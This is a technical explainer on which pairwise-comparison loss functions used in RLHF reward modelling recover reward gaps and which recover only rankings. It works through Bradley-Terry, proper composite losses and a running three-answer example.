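# Loss functions for learning rewards from pairwise comparisons: which recover the size of the reward and which recover only the ranking

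## How does a reward model get numbers from pairwise comparisons?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, which represents how good the answer is. Developers of large language models train reward models on human judgements and then use the rewards to improve the language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players this way and found that in some domains people compare two behaviours more easily than they score one. The training data therefore usually consists of judgements such as "for this prompt, answer A is better than answer B" rather than numerical scores.

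A loss function measures how badly the model's current rewards fit the recorded comparisons, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The choice of loss function determines what the learned rewards mean. With some loss functions, the difference between two rewards can be converted back into the probability that people prefer the first answer to the second, while with others only the order of the rewards is meaningful.

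### From a judgement to a probability

Suppose a judge reads a prompt and two answers, a and b, and picks a. The record consists of the pair (a, b) and a label y, which equals +1 when the judge prefers the first answer and -1 when the judge prefers the second. (Christiano and colleagues also let judges declare a tie, which counted half for each side. Much later work leaves ties out.)

Another judge might have picked b. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. So each label reflects a preference probability, eta(a, b), which is the probability that a judge prefers a to b. Swapping the answers gives eta(b, a) = 1 - eta(a, b).

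The Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons, connects this probability to a reward function r. It assumes that

eta(a, b) = sigma(r(a) - r(b)), where sigma(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z)).

The difference r(a) - r(b) is the reward gap. When the gap is zero, a wins with probability one half, and when it is large and positive, a wins with probability close to one. Solving for the gap gives r(a) - r(b) = ln(eta/(1 - eta)), so the reward gap equals the logarithm of the odds that a wins. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which estimates who will win from the difference between two players' points.

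A small example will serve from here on. Three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, have true rewards 3, 1 and 0.

| Pair | Reward gap | Preference probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 0.881 | 7.4 to 1 |
| B against C | 1 | 0.731 | 2.7 to 1 |
| A against C | 3 | 0.953 | 20 to 1 |

This is about as noisy as real data. Two judges who answer independently would agree on A against B 79% of the time and on B against C 61% of the time. The agreement rate reported for InstructGPT lies between the two.

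The odds in the last row are the product of the odds above them. The Bradley-Terry model assumes this relationship holds, so the first two probabilities determine the third. Real preferences can violate this assumption, and the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways this happens. People's preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. Different annotators may also want different things.

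*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the sigmoid function sigma from a model of how a judge chooses between two answers. The judge perceives each answer's reward plus a personal bias, and picks the answer with the higher total. If the biases are independent draws from Gumbel distributions (bell-like curves with a longer right tail) with the same scale, their difference follows the logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. If the difference instead follows a standard normal distribution, the result is a version of Thurstone's 1927 model, in which a reward gap of 2 means the judge picks the higher-reward answer with probability 0.977, rather than 0.881 under Bradley-Terry. The conversion between reward gaps and probabilities is therefore an assumption about people's errors, and it comes before any choice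 of loss.

### Reward learning as classification

Predicting the label of a pair is a binary classification problem. The model computes a score g(a, b) for the pair. A positive score means the model predicts that the judge will prefer a, and a negative score means it predicts that the judge will prefer b. Gradient-based training can't directly minimize the number of wrong predictions, because a small change in a score doesn't change that number unless the score crosses zero.

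Training therefore replaces the error count with a surrogate loss, a function phi(z) that an optimiser can handle. Here z = y g(a, b), the score with its sign flipped when the judge preferred the second answer, so z is positive exactly when the prediction is right. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that phi can come from the losses statisticians had already developed for classification, including the logistic, hinge, squared and exponential losses.

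The expected loss, or risk, is the average of phi(y g(a, b)) over all pairs and all labels that judges might give. For one pair with preference probability eta and score s, it comes to

eta phi(s) + (1 - eta) phi(-s).

The minimiser is the score, or the whole scoring function, at which the risk is lowest. Real training uses an average over finitely many records, but with unlimited data a flexible enough model would approach the minimiser of the risk. That minimiser therefore determines what a loss can recover in principle.

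Unlike in ordinary classification, swapping the two answers in a pair flips the label, so the records "(a, b), label +1" and "(b, a), label -1" describe the same judgement. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build much of their analysis on this symmetry in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. The score g should also change sign when the answers are swapped: g(b, a) = -g(a, b). Many datasets store the winning answer first, so without this requirement a classifier could reach perfect accuracy by always predicting "first".

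Reward models satisfy the flipping requirement through a stronger one, the difference restriction, which says that the score of a pair must be r(a) - r(b) for a single reward function r. The flipping requirement alone would leave the scores of the three pairs in the example independent of each other. Under the difference restriction, the score of A against C must equal the score of A against B plus the score of B against C. With 100 answers there are 4,950 pairs, but only 99 of their scores can be independent. Tang and colleagues remark that a model of pairs without this restriction would generally describe preferences better. Reward models use the restriction because RLHF then maximises the reward, which requires each answer to have its own number.

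The usual choice of phi is the logistic loss, phi(z) = log(1 + exp(-z)), which equals -log sigma(z). When z is the reward gap, the loss is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the judge's choice, so minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) implements it in one line of code, which averages over a batch the negative log-sigmoid of the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. InstructGPT's reward model used the same loss. Its labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs.

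In the running example, the expected logistic loss for A against B is 0.693 at a score of 0, 0.432 at 1, 0.365 at 2 and 0.495 at 4. The loss is lowest at exactly 2, the true gap, because its slope at score s is sigma(s) - eta, which is zero only where sigma(s) equals the preference probability eta. The logistic loss is therefore a class probability estimation (CPE) loss, one whose minimiser determines the preference probability exactly. Tang and colleagues note that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, the reward that minimises the logistic loss differs from the true one only by a constant.

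In practice, nobody observes the probability of 0.881. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where people compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each individual answer appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore has to estimate the probability from many similar pairs, which it can do because it computes the reward from features of the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and learning it amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features.

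RLHF then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high learned reward, with a penalty for differing too much from a reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips the separate reward model. DPO replaces r(a) in the logistic loss with a multiple of log(pi(a)/pi_ref(a)), where pi(a) and pi_ref(a) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to answer a. It therefore fits the reward and the language model in one step.

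### What comparisons can and cannot identify

No loss function can extract more than the judgements contain, so "recovering the reward" needs a definition that respects some limits.

The first limit is that comparisons can't determine the zero point of the reward. Rewards of 13, 11 and 10 have the same gaps as 3, 1 and 0, so they produce the same probabilities and the same data. Developers therefore choose the zero point themselves. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that answers written by the labellers scored 0 on average, and Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to have zero mean and constant standard deviation.

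If judges compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own free constant, so a reward of 5 on one prompt need not mean a better answer than a reward of 4 on another. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by a function of the prompt alone, and such functions imply the same preferences between answers to the same prompt. Separate constants would also arise within one prompt if its answers fell into two groups with no comparisons between them. Comparisons across prompts, which Sun and colleagues argue for on other grounds, would fix the prompts' constants relative to one another.

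Comparisons determine the gaps between rewards only relative to the judges' noise scale. Sun and colleagues include this scale in the formula as b, which gives eta(a, b) = sigma((r(a) - r(b))/b), where the b under the fraction bar is the noise scale, not the answer. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 with noise scale 1 give the same three probabilities as rewards of 6, 2 and 0 with noise scale 2, so no amount of comparison data can separate the two cases. The Bradley-Terry model sets the scale to 1 and absorbs it into the rewards, so one unit of reward is the gap that multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. If a company replaced its judges with more careful ones whose noise scale was half as large, the learned gaps would double even though no answer had changed.

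Exact recovery, then, means learning every reward gap correctly in the unit that the assumed noise defines, which leaves one added constant open.

The problem is worse when the noise varies from answer to answer. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a model in which each answer's perceived quality has a normal distribution with its own mean and spread. They prove that multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged. They address this by collecting two coarse labels for each answer, which record whether its quality clears a low threshold and whether it clears a high one. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem because its noise is fixed, but if judges disagree about a pair for reasons unrelated to the size of the gap in quality, the model can represent that disagreement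 only as a smaller gap.

If the judges' choices have no randomness, the comparisons determine only the order of the rewards. For example, if every judge always prefers A to B and B to C, rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit the data, and so do 100, 99 and 0. The logistic loss then has no minimiser, because it keeps falling as the gap between rewards grows. For a pair with a certain outcome, it is 0.127 at a gap of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Tang and colleagues describe this drift of the gap towards infinity for data that the model can separate perfectly. The drift can also affect ordinary datasets, because a pair judged only once looks the same as a pair with a certain outcome. A flexible model trained on the same records many times can keep widening such gaps, which is probably part of the overfitting that leads most developers to train reward models for a single pass.

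*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the general versions of these statements for sequential tasks, where each step carries a reward and judges compare trajectories by total discounted reward. The noisy judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap between totals multiplied by a given constant. Unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories then determine every difference between totals, but not a constant added to all of them. If judges can also compare fragments, including an empty one, the comparisons determine the added constant too, but only because an empty fragment has a total of zero by definition. No answer to a prompt has a reward defined as zero in this way.

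For a judge without noise, Skalse and colleagues find that what the comparisons reveal depends on the task. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never alters the comparisons. In some tasks, that is the only undetectable change to the rewards of possible steps, because comparing sums of several steps also constrains the ratios of rewards. In others, any change that preserves the order and keeps zero at zero is also undetectable. Single answers have no steps to add up, so comparing them reveals only their order. Error-prone judges thus provide more information than perfect ones, because the size of the gap between two rewards shows up only in how often judges prefer the option with the lower reward. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data, and that many other kinds of noise would not provide the same information.

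One way to learn the size of rewards from noiseless judges is to ask them about gambles. Suppose a judge must choose between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. If the rewards for A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0, the coin flip averages 1.5 and the judge chooses it. If they are 3, 2 and 0, the order is the same but the judge chooses B. Skalse and colleagues use a classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern to show that enough such choices determine the total rewards up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. But standard RLHF collects only choices without gambles. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These two choices don't show which preference is stronger, so the paper uses side information such as how long the person took to answer. Without such information, the only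 evidence for the size of a reward is how often judges choose one option over another, and a loss function has to preserve those frequencies to recover it.

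## Which losses let a preference probability be read off the score?

A loss preserves the frequencies of judges' choices if a pair's preference probability can be calculated from the score that minimises the loss. Statisticians worked out which losses have this property long before anyone trained reward models. They began with the simpler case of a forecaster who states a probability directly.

### Proper losses

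Suppose a model states a probability q that a judge will prefer answer A to answer B. The absolute loss is 1 - q if the judge picks A and q if the judge picks B. In the running example, the true probability is 0.881. Stating 0.881 gives an expected loss of 0.210, while stating 1 gives only 0.119. A model trained with this loss would therefore learn to state 1 whenever A is more popular, however slight its lead.

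If the losses are the squares of these amounts, (1 - q)^2 and q^2, exaggerating the probability no longer lowers the expected loss, which is 0.105 at q = 0.881 and 0.119 at q = 1. In general, the expected loss equals (q - eta)^2 + eta(1 - eta). Only the first term depends on q, so the expected loss is always lowest when q = eta.

A loss on stated probabilities is proper if, for every true probability eta, stating eta gives the lowest expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other statement gives a higher expected loss. The squared loss on probabilities is strictly proper. So is the log loss, which equals -ln q if the judge picks A and -ln(1 - q) if the judge picks B, where q is the stated probability that the judge picks A. The absolute loss is not proper. Another loss predicts A whenever q is above one half and counts the errors. It is proper but not strictly proper. If eta is 0.881,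 for example, stating 0.6 or 0.99 gives the same expected loss as stating 0.881, because all three lead to the same prediction.

In *Composite Binary Losses*, Reid and Williamson (2010) extended the theory of proper losses to the real-valued scores that most classifiers produce. They traced one of its central theorems to Savage, a statistician who studied how to get people to report their true beliefs, and much of its modern form to Buja, Stuetzle and Shen.

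### Links and the derivative test

A reward model assigns a pair a score v, which can be any real number. An invertible link function psi turns a probability into a score, and its inverse turns the score back into a probability. A composite loss applies the inverse link to the score and then applies a loss on probabilities to the result. If that loss on probabilities is strictly proper, the combination is a strictly proper composite loss. Its expected value is lowest at v = psi(eta), where eta is the true preference probability, and the inverse link converts this score back into eta.

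The losses in preference learning usually come as a single formula phi(z), with no link in sight. Whether phi can be split into a strictly proper loss and a link takes a short calculation. Consider one pair whose score v is unrestricted, so that the scores of other pairs have no effect on it. Its expected loss is eta phi(v) + (1 - eta) phi(-v), and the slope of this at v is

eta phi'(v) - (1 - eta) phi'(-v).

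At a smooth minimum the slope is zero. Solving for eta gives

eta = phi'(-v) / (phi'(v) + phi'(-v)).

With q(v) denoting the right-hand side, the slope equals -(phi'(v) + phi'(-v)) times (q(v) - eta), and the first factor is positive for a useful loss. If q(v) also rises strictly with v, the expected loss falls while q(v) is below eta and rises once q(v) is above it, so its only minimum is at the score where q(v) = eta. Such a loss recovers every probability that q(v) takes.

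Reid and Williamson prove that a differentiable phi is a proper composite loss exactly when its inverse link is this q(v). Swapping the two answers changes v to -v, and the formula correctly gives q(-v) = 1 - q(v), so a score of zero always corresponds to a probability of one half.

A loss function has no derivative at a corner. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, give a condition that needs no derivatives: no score may be optimal for two different probabilities. Otherwise, the score would not show which of the two had produced it.

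### Five losses on one pair

The logistic loss has derivative phi'(z) = -sigma(-z), so the denominator phi'(v) + phi'(-v) equals -sigma(-v) - sigma(v) = -1. The test then gives q(v) = sigma(v), which is strictly increasing and takes every value between 0 and 1. The minimiser is therefore the log odds, v = ln(eta/(1 - eta)), which equals the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model.

The squared loss is phi(z) = (1 - z)^2, with derivative -2(1 - z). The denominator is -2(1 - v) - 2(1 + v) = -4, so q(v) = (1 + v)/2, and the minimiser is v = 2 eta - 1. For the gaps of 1, 2 and 3 in the running example, the scores are 0.46, 0.76 and 0.91. Each determines its probability as precisely as the logistic scores do, but the scores are not proportional to the gaps. The scores for B against C (0.46) and A against B (0.76) also sum to 1.22, while the score for A against C is 0.91. This mismatch matters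 when a model has to compute all three scores from a single reward function.

The exponential loss, phi(z) = exp(-z), comes from boosting, a technique that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Its derivative is -exp(-z), so

q(v) = exp(v) / (exp(v) + exp(-v)) = sigma(2v),

and the minimiser is half the log odds. The three scores are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The factor of one half has no deeper meaning, because using exp(-z/2) as the loss would remove it.

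But someone who ignores the factor will get the probabilities wrong. Practitioners are used to applying sigma to a difference between rewards, which for a model trained with the exponential loss would turn the score of 1 for A against B into a probability of 0.731 instead of 0.881. With the squared loss, the same habit would give 0.682. Reid and Williamson point out more generally that a loss determines its own conversion from score to probability, and that any other conversion is inconsistent with it.

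These three losses are convex, meaning that their curves never bend downwards, and convexity makes a loss easier to minimise. It is tempting to conclude that convexity is what preserves the probability. The Savage loss, which Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos proposed in 2009, is a counterexample. Its formula is phi(z) = 1/(1 + exp(2z))^2. The derivative is -4 exp(2z)/(1 + exp(2z))^3, and after multiplying out the powers the test gives

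q(v) = exp(4v) / (exp(2v) + exp(4v)) = sigma(2v).

The minimiser of the expected Savage loss is half the log odds, as for the exponential loss. But the Savage loss isn't convex, because it falls from 1 to 0 as z increases, and a convex function that levels off at both ends must be constant.

The Savage loss is closely related to the squared loss. Since 1/(1 + exp(2v)) equals 1 - q(v), the Savage loss is (1 - q)^2, the squared loss on stated probabilities, combined with a logistic link. The ordinary squared loss, (1 - v)^2, equals 4(1 - q)^2, which is the same loss on probabilities multiplied by four and combined with a straight-line link. The loss on probabilities determines whether a composite loss recovers the probability, but convexity also depends on the link. Reid and Williamson give an exact condition for convexity in terms of both. By that condition, the Savage loss is concave wherever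 the model gives the judge's actual choice a probability below one third.

The Savage loss can make training difficult. For a single pair, the expected value of any proper composite loss with a smooth invertible link falls and then rises as the score difference increases, so the Savage loss has no false minimum. But false minima are possible when the loss is averaged over many pairs whose scores depend on shared parameters. Training can also stall if the model starts out confidently wrong. For example, if the model gives A a probability of 0.0003 of beating B when the truth is 0.881, the slope of the expected Savage loss is about -0.001, compared with -0.88 for the logistic loss.

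The hinge loss, phi(z) = max(0, 1 - z), fails in the opposite way, because it is convex but does not let the probability be recovered from the score. It is standard in support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Its slope is -1 below z = 1 and 0 above. The test therefore gives q(v) = 1/2 for every score between -1 and 1, 1 for every score above 1, and 0 for every score below -1. No score has q(v) = 0.881. The expected loss for A against B falls to 0.238 at v = 1, then rises to 0.358 at v = 2. The minimum is also at exactly 1 for B against C and for A against C. The score preserves only the sign of eta - 1/2, which shows which answer is more popular but not by how much.

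Reid and Williamson also examine a smoothed version of the hinge, phi(z) = ln(1 + exp(k(1 - z)))/k, which approaches the hinge as k grows. (Their text mistakenly has k going to zero.) The smoothed loss passes the derivative test for every k, so the probability can be recovered from the score in theory, but the loss can be nearly useless for this in practice because the scores are so close together. At k = 10 the minimising scores for gaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 1.05, 1.19 and 1.29. At k = 100 they are 1.005, 1.019 and 1.029, so an error of about 0.01 in a score could confuse a gap of 2 with a gap of 3.

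People who want probabilities from a support vector machine often fit a logistic regression to its scores afterwards, a remedy that Mey and Loog mention. This can help only to the extent that the model has not reached the unrestricted minimiser. If every pair with a clear favourite had a score of 1 or -1, the regression would have only two input values.

The table collects these results and adds the squared hinge, the error count (the zero-one loss) and three symmetric losses. For a symmetric loss, phi'(v) and phi'(-v) are equal, so q(v) is one half wherever the slope is nonzero.

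| Loss | phi(z) | Minimising score for one pair | Convex? | Recovers eta? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(-z)) | ln(eta/(1 - eta)) | yes | yes |
| Squared | (1 - z)^2 | 2 eta - 1 | yes | yes |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 - z)^2 | 2 eta - 1 | yes | yes |
| Exponential | exp(-z) | (1/2) ln(eta/(1 - eta)) | yes | yes |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(2z))^2 | (1/2) ln(eta/(1 - eta)) | no | yes |
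| Hinge | max(0, 1 - z) | sign(eta - 1/2) | yes | no |
| Zero-one | 1 if z < 0, otherwise 0 | any score with the sign of eta - 1/2 | no | no |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(z)) | sign(eta - 1/2), for scores in [-1, 1] | no | no |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, 1/2 - z/2)) | sign(eta - 1/2), for scores in [-1, 1] | no | no |
| Unhinged | 1 - z | sign(eta - 1/2), for scores in [-1, 1] | yes | no |

The calculations above can be checked against two published tables. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, list eight losses with their minimisers, and Nishimori and colleagues list seven for use with preferences, without minimisers. Six losses appear in both tables, which agree with each other and with the calculations above on which are convex and which recover the probability. The Savage loss appears only in the earlier table and the exponential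 loss only in the later one. Nishimori and colleagues also say that the exact reward can be recovered from the probability if the relationship between the two is known, as it is under the Bradley-Terry model. This holds for the score of a single pair considered alone, but a reward model's scores can't be set independently for each pair.

### Excess loss as a distance between probabilities

The derivative test shows which losses work, and a look at the excess loss shows why. The excess loss is the amount by which the expected loss at some score exceeds the lowest possible expected loss for that pair. For the logistic loss, with q = sigma(v), it equals

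eta ln(eta/q) + (1 - eta) ln((1 - eta)/(1 - q)),

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and the estimated probability, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For the squared loss (1 - v)^2 it equals 4(eta - q)^2. Both are zero when q = eta and positive everywhere else. Minimising the expected loss therefore amounts to moving the estimated probability as close to the true one as possible, even though no record in the data contains a probability. If a model puts A against B at 0.731 instead of 0.881, the logistic excess is 0.067 and the squared excess is 0.090.

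Savage's theorem can be pictured by plotting expected loss against the true probability eta. Each stated probability q gives a straight line, because the expected loss is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, the loss if the judge picks A and the loss if the judge picks B. The lowest points across the lines for all q form a curve that bends downwards, which is the best achievable expected loss. For a proper loss, the line for q touches this curve at eta = q, and its height above the curve at any other eta is the excess loss. Reid and Williamson note that this height is a Bregman divergence, the general name for the distance between a curved function and its tangent.

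The shape of the curve explains the difference between the losses. The curve is 4 eta(1 - eta) for the squared loss, 2 times the square root of eta(1 - eta) for the exponential loss, and the entropy of the judge's choice for the logistic loss. These three curves bend everywhere, so each line touches the curve at only one point. For the hinge loss, the curve is 2 min(eta, 1 - eta), which has two straight sides. The line for a score of 1 lies along the whole right side, so that score is optimal for every probability from one half to 1.

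Reid and Williamson describe a proper loss as a weighted total of penalties, one for each threshold c between 0 and 1. Each penalty depends on a decision about whether the probability is above or below c. Deciding "above" brings a penalty of c if the judge then picks B, and deciding "below" brings a penalty of 1 - c if the judge then picks A. "Above" is therefore the better decision exactly when eta is greater than c. The weight on each threshold equals the curvature of the curve at that probability. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen showed that a proper loss is strictly proper exactly when no interval of thresholds has zero weight.

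In these terms, the error count puts all its weight on the threshold of one half. A classification-calibrated loss, whose unrestricted minimiser identifies the more popular answer, needs to be right only at that threshold, which is enough to recover a ranking. Recovering preference probabilities requires a loss to be right at every threshold, and Reid and Williamson prove that a loss on probabilities meets this requirement if and only if it is strictly proper.

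Strictly proper losses weight probability thresholds differently. The squared loss weights all thresholds equally. The logistic loss weights a threshold c in proportion to 1/(c(1 - c)), so its weight is 25 times as high at 0.99 as at 0.5. For the exponential loss, the ratio is 127. Suppose a model gives A a 0.999 probability of being preferred to C, when the true probability is 0.953. The excess logistic loss is 0.138, about thirty times what it would be for an error of the same size on an evenly matched pair. The excess squared loss is 0.009 in both cases. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, minimizing either loss recovers the true probabilities. The weighting matters when the model can't fit every probability, because it affects which errors remain.

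### Estimating probabilities from finite data

In practice, we fit a model by minimising the average loss over n records, choosing from a limited set of scoring functions. Mey and Loog study the natural estimate in this setting, which converts each case's fitted score into a probability using the loss's q(v).

With unlimited data, a loss that recovers probabilities gives the correct estimate if and only if the model can represent the true probabilities once its scores are converted to probabilities. Reward models can represent fewer probabilities because they must score each pair as the difference between two rewards. If the model can't represent the true probabilities, training leads to the closest ones it can represent, with distance measured by the excess loss. The logistic loss therefore gives the best approximation in Kullback-Leibler divergence and the squared loss gives the best in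 squared error, and these can be different functions.

The squared loss also has a weakness in its conversion, (1 + v)/2, which gives valid probabilities only for scores between -1 and 1. A score of 1.4 would give a probability of 1.2. One proposed remedy is to round impossible values to 0 or 1, but Mey and Loog show with a small example that this can give the wrong probabilities. Three cases lie at positions -1, 0 and 3 on a line and have true probabilities 0, 1/3 and 1. The model's score must be a linear function of position. With the squared hinge loss, the line 2x - 1/3 recovers all three probabilities. The outer scores lie beyond -1 and 1, so they convert to 0 and 1, and the middle score of -1/3 converts to 1/3. (The paper prints the intercept as -1/4, which would give 3/8.) The squared loss increases when a score moves past -1 or 1, even in the correct direction, so it pulls the outer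 scores back towards those values and tilts the whole line. The best line is about 0.49x - 0.44, which gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.28 and 1 after this rounding.

Impossible values also occur in practice. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) examined systems that decide when to hand a case to a human expert. An established loss for these systems lets one estimate the probability that the expert is right. The estimate is valid at the minimiser of the expected loss, but the formula can produce any positive number. In a test on 10,000 small photographs, 39.4% of the estimates were above 1. Rounding them down to 1 left an average gap of 7.58 percentage points between estimated and actual accuracy. The gap was 3.01 points for a version built on the logistic loss, whose conversion always gives a value between 0 and 1.

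Learning theory gives upper bounds on how far the expected loss of a model fitted to n records exceeds the lowest expected loss in its model class. These bounds typically shrink like (C/n)^b, where C measures the complexity of the class and b is between 1/2 and 1. Mey and Loog convert them into statements about probabilities. For the logistic loss, the excess loss on a pair is at least 2(eta - q)^2, so an estimate that is off by more than t has an excess above 2t^2. If the average excess over all pairs is B, the fraction of pairs with such an error is at most B/(2t^2), since a larger fraction would push the average above B.

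For example, an average excess of 0.002 guarantees that at most 10% of pairs have estimates off by more than 0.1. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 while keeping the 10% requires a quarter of the excess, which by these bounds takes four times as many records if b is 1 and sixteen times as many if b is 1/2. The squared loss on stated probabilities has the same kind of guarantee, with t^2 in place of 2t^2, so the two guarantees differ only by a constant factor.

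This theory applies only loosely to reward models. It assumes independent records, but the pairs that InstructGPT's developers extracted from a single ranking share answers and a judge. It also assumes that the model can represent the truth. For a network with billions of parameters trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, a generic complexity term could easily be so large that the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The result is more useful for understanding what accuracy depends on than for predicting how accurate a particular reward model will be.

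Accurate probabilities don't guarantee accurate reward gaps either, because a small change in a probability near 0 or 1 changes the log odds a lot. If the estimate for an evenly matched pair is 0.53 instead of 0.50, the implied gap is 0.12 instead of 0. For A against C, whose true gap is 3, an estimate that is 0.03 too high implies a gap of 4.0, and one that is 0.03 too low implies a gap of 2.5. For n repeated judgements of a single pair, the estimated log odds have a large-sample variance of 1/(n eta(1 - eta)). Measuring a gap of 3 as precisely as a gap of 0 therefore takes about 5.5 times as many judgements, and a gap of 6 takes about 100 times as many.

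## When does a recovered probability give back the exact reward?

Nishimori and colleagues use a strictly proper composite loss to get the preference probability of each pair from recorded preferences, then use a known preference model, such as Bradley-Terry, to convert that probability into the difference between the two rewards. They conclude that such losses allow exact recovery of the reward, and they list the logistic, squared and exponential losses as examples.

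The first step assumes that each pair can have whatever score minimises its own expected loss. But the same paper trains only scores of the form r(a) - r(b), and it doesn't show that the minimising scores have this form. The conclusion follows if they do. Otherwise, training has to trade off the loss on some pairs against the loss on others, and the inverse link no longer returns the preference probability.

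### Scores that have to add up

The table below shows the best score for each pair considered alone, then the scores that minimise the risk when all three must come from one reward function. The scores are for unlimited data and equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs.

| Loss | Best scores for single pairs (A-B, B-C, A-C) | Scores from one reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
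| Exponential | 1, 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 0.5, 1.5 |
| Savage | 1, 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 0.5, 1.5 |
| Squared | 0.762, 0.462, 0.905 | 0.655, 0.356, 1.011 |
| Squared hinge | 0.762, 0.462, 0.905 | 0.665, 0.366, 1.031 |

The logistic loss recovers the exact reward gaps because its best score for each pair is the log odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of A over B and of B over C sum to the log odds of A over C. The rewards 3, 1 and 0 therefore give every pair its best score, and any other gaps give a higher loss. The exponential and Savage losses recover exactly half of each gap, which a developer can correct by doubling the learned rewards.

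For the squared loss, the first two best scores add up to 0.319 more than the third, so training produces a least-squares compromise that spreads the mismatch evenly, lowering each of the first two scores by 0.106 and raising the third by 0.106. The usual conversion, (1 + v)/2, then gives probabilities of 0.828, 0.678 and 1.006 instead of 0.881, 0.731 and 0.953. More data can't correct this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

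The claim of exact recovery therefore holds for the logistic and exponential losses but not for the squared loss, at least for reward models as Nishimori and colleagues define them.

The squared loss produces the same mismatch for any three answers with different rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 2 eta - 1 equals the hyperbolic tangent of half the reward gap. If m and n are the best squared-loss scores for A against B and for B against C, the best score for A against C is (m + n)/(1 + mn). This is less than m + n whenever both gaps are positive, as they are when A, B and C are ordered from highest to lowest reward.

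The shortfall is negligible when the gaps are small. With rewards of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the true gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. The squared loss learns gaps that, when doubled, are 0.199, 0.099 and 0.298, all within 1% of the truth. But human preferences are often stronger than such small gaps would produce. If every pair had the same reward gap, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would imply a gap of about 1.6.

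### What the squared loss learns instead

The compromise has a simple general form when the two answers in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution. This is a reasonable description of a developer who samples two answers to a prompt from one language model. Apart from a constant, the risk of a reward function r is then

E[(r(a) - r(b) - (2 eta(a, b) - 1))^2],

where E denotes the average over both draws. To find the minimum, hold all rewards fixed except r(a). The slope with respect to r(a) is zero when the errors for a average to zero over its opponents, so

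r(a) - E[r(b)] = E[2 eta(a, b) - 1] = 2 w(a) - 1.

Here the averages are taken over the opponent b, and w(a) is the average win rate, the probability that a beats a randomly drawn opponent. Since E[r(b)] is the same for every answer a, the learned reward is 2 w(a) plus a constant.

In the running example, the average win rates of A, B and C are 0.778, 0.450 and 0.272. (These averages include each answer paired with a copy of itself, which counts as a win half the time. Such pairs always have a score of zero, so including them doesn't affect training.) Doubling the differences between these win rates gives 0.655 for A against B and 0.356 for B against C, as in the table.

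The derivation doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model. Average win rates exist for any preferences, including circular ones, so the squared loss learns something meaningful even when no reward function explains the judges' choices. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no learned reward gap can exceed 2, however large the true gap is.

Average win rates also depend on the opponents. Suppose 80% of the sampled answers are copies of A, 10% are copies of B, and 10% are copies of C. The learned gaps become 0.730 for A against B and 0.207 for B against C, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. If C accounts for the 80% instead, they become 0.507 and 0.430, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. The judges' preferences are the same in both cases, and the true ratio is 2 to 1. The logistic loss returns gaps of 2 and 1 for either mixture, because the same rewards minimize the loss on every pair, regardless of how the pairs are weighted.

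These changes preserve the order of the answers as long as the answers are drawn independently. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer with a higher reward has a better chance against every opponent, and so a higher average win rate. If pairs are chosen in other ways, the squared loss can reverse a ranking.

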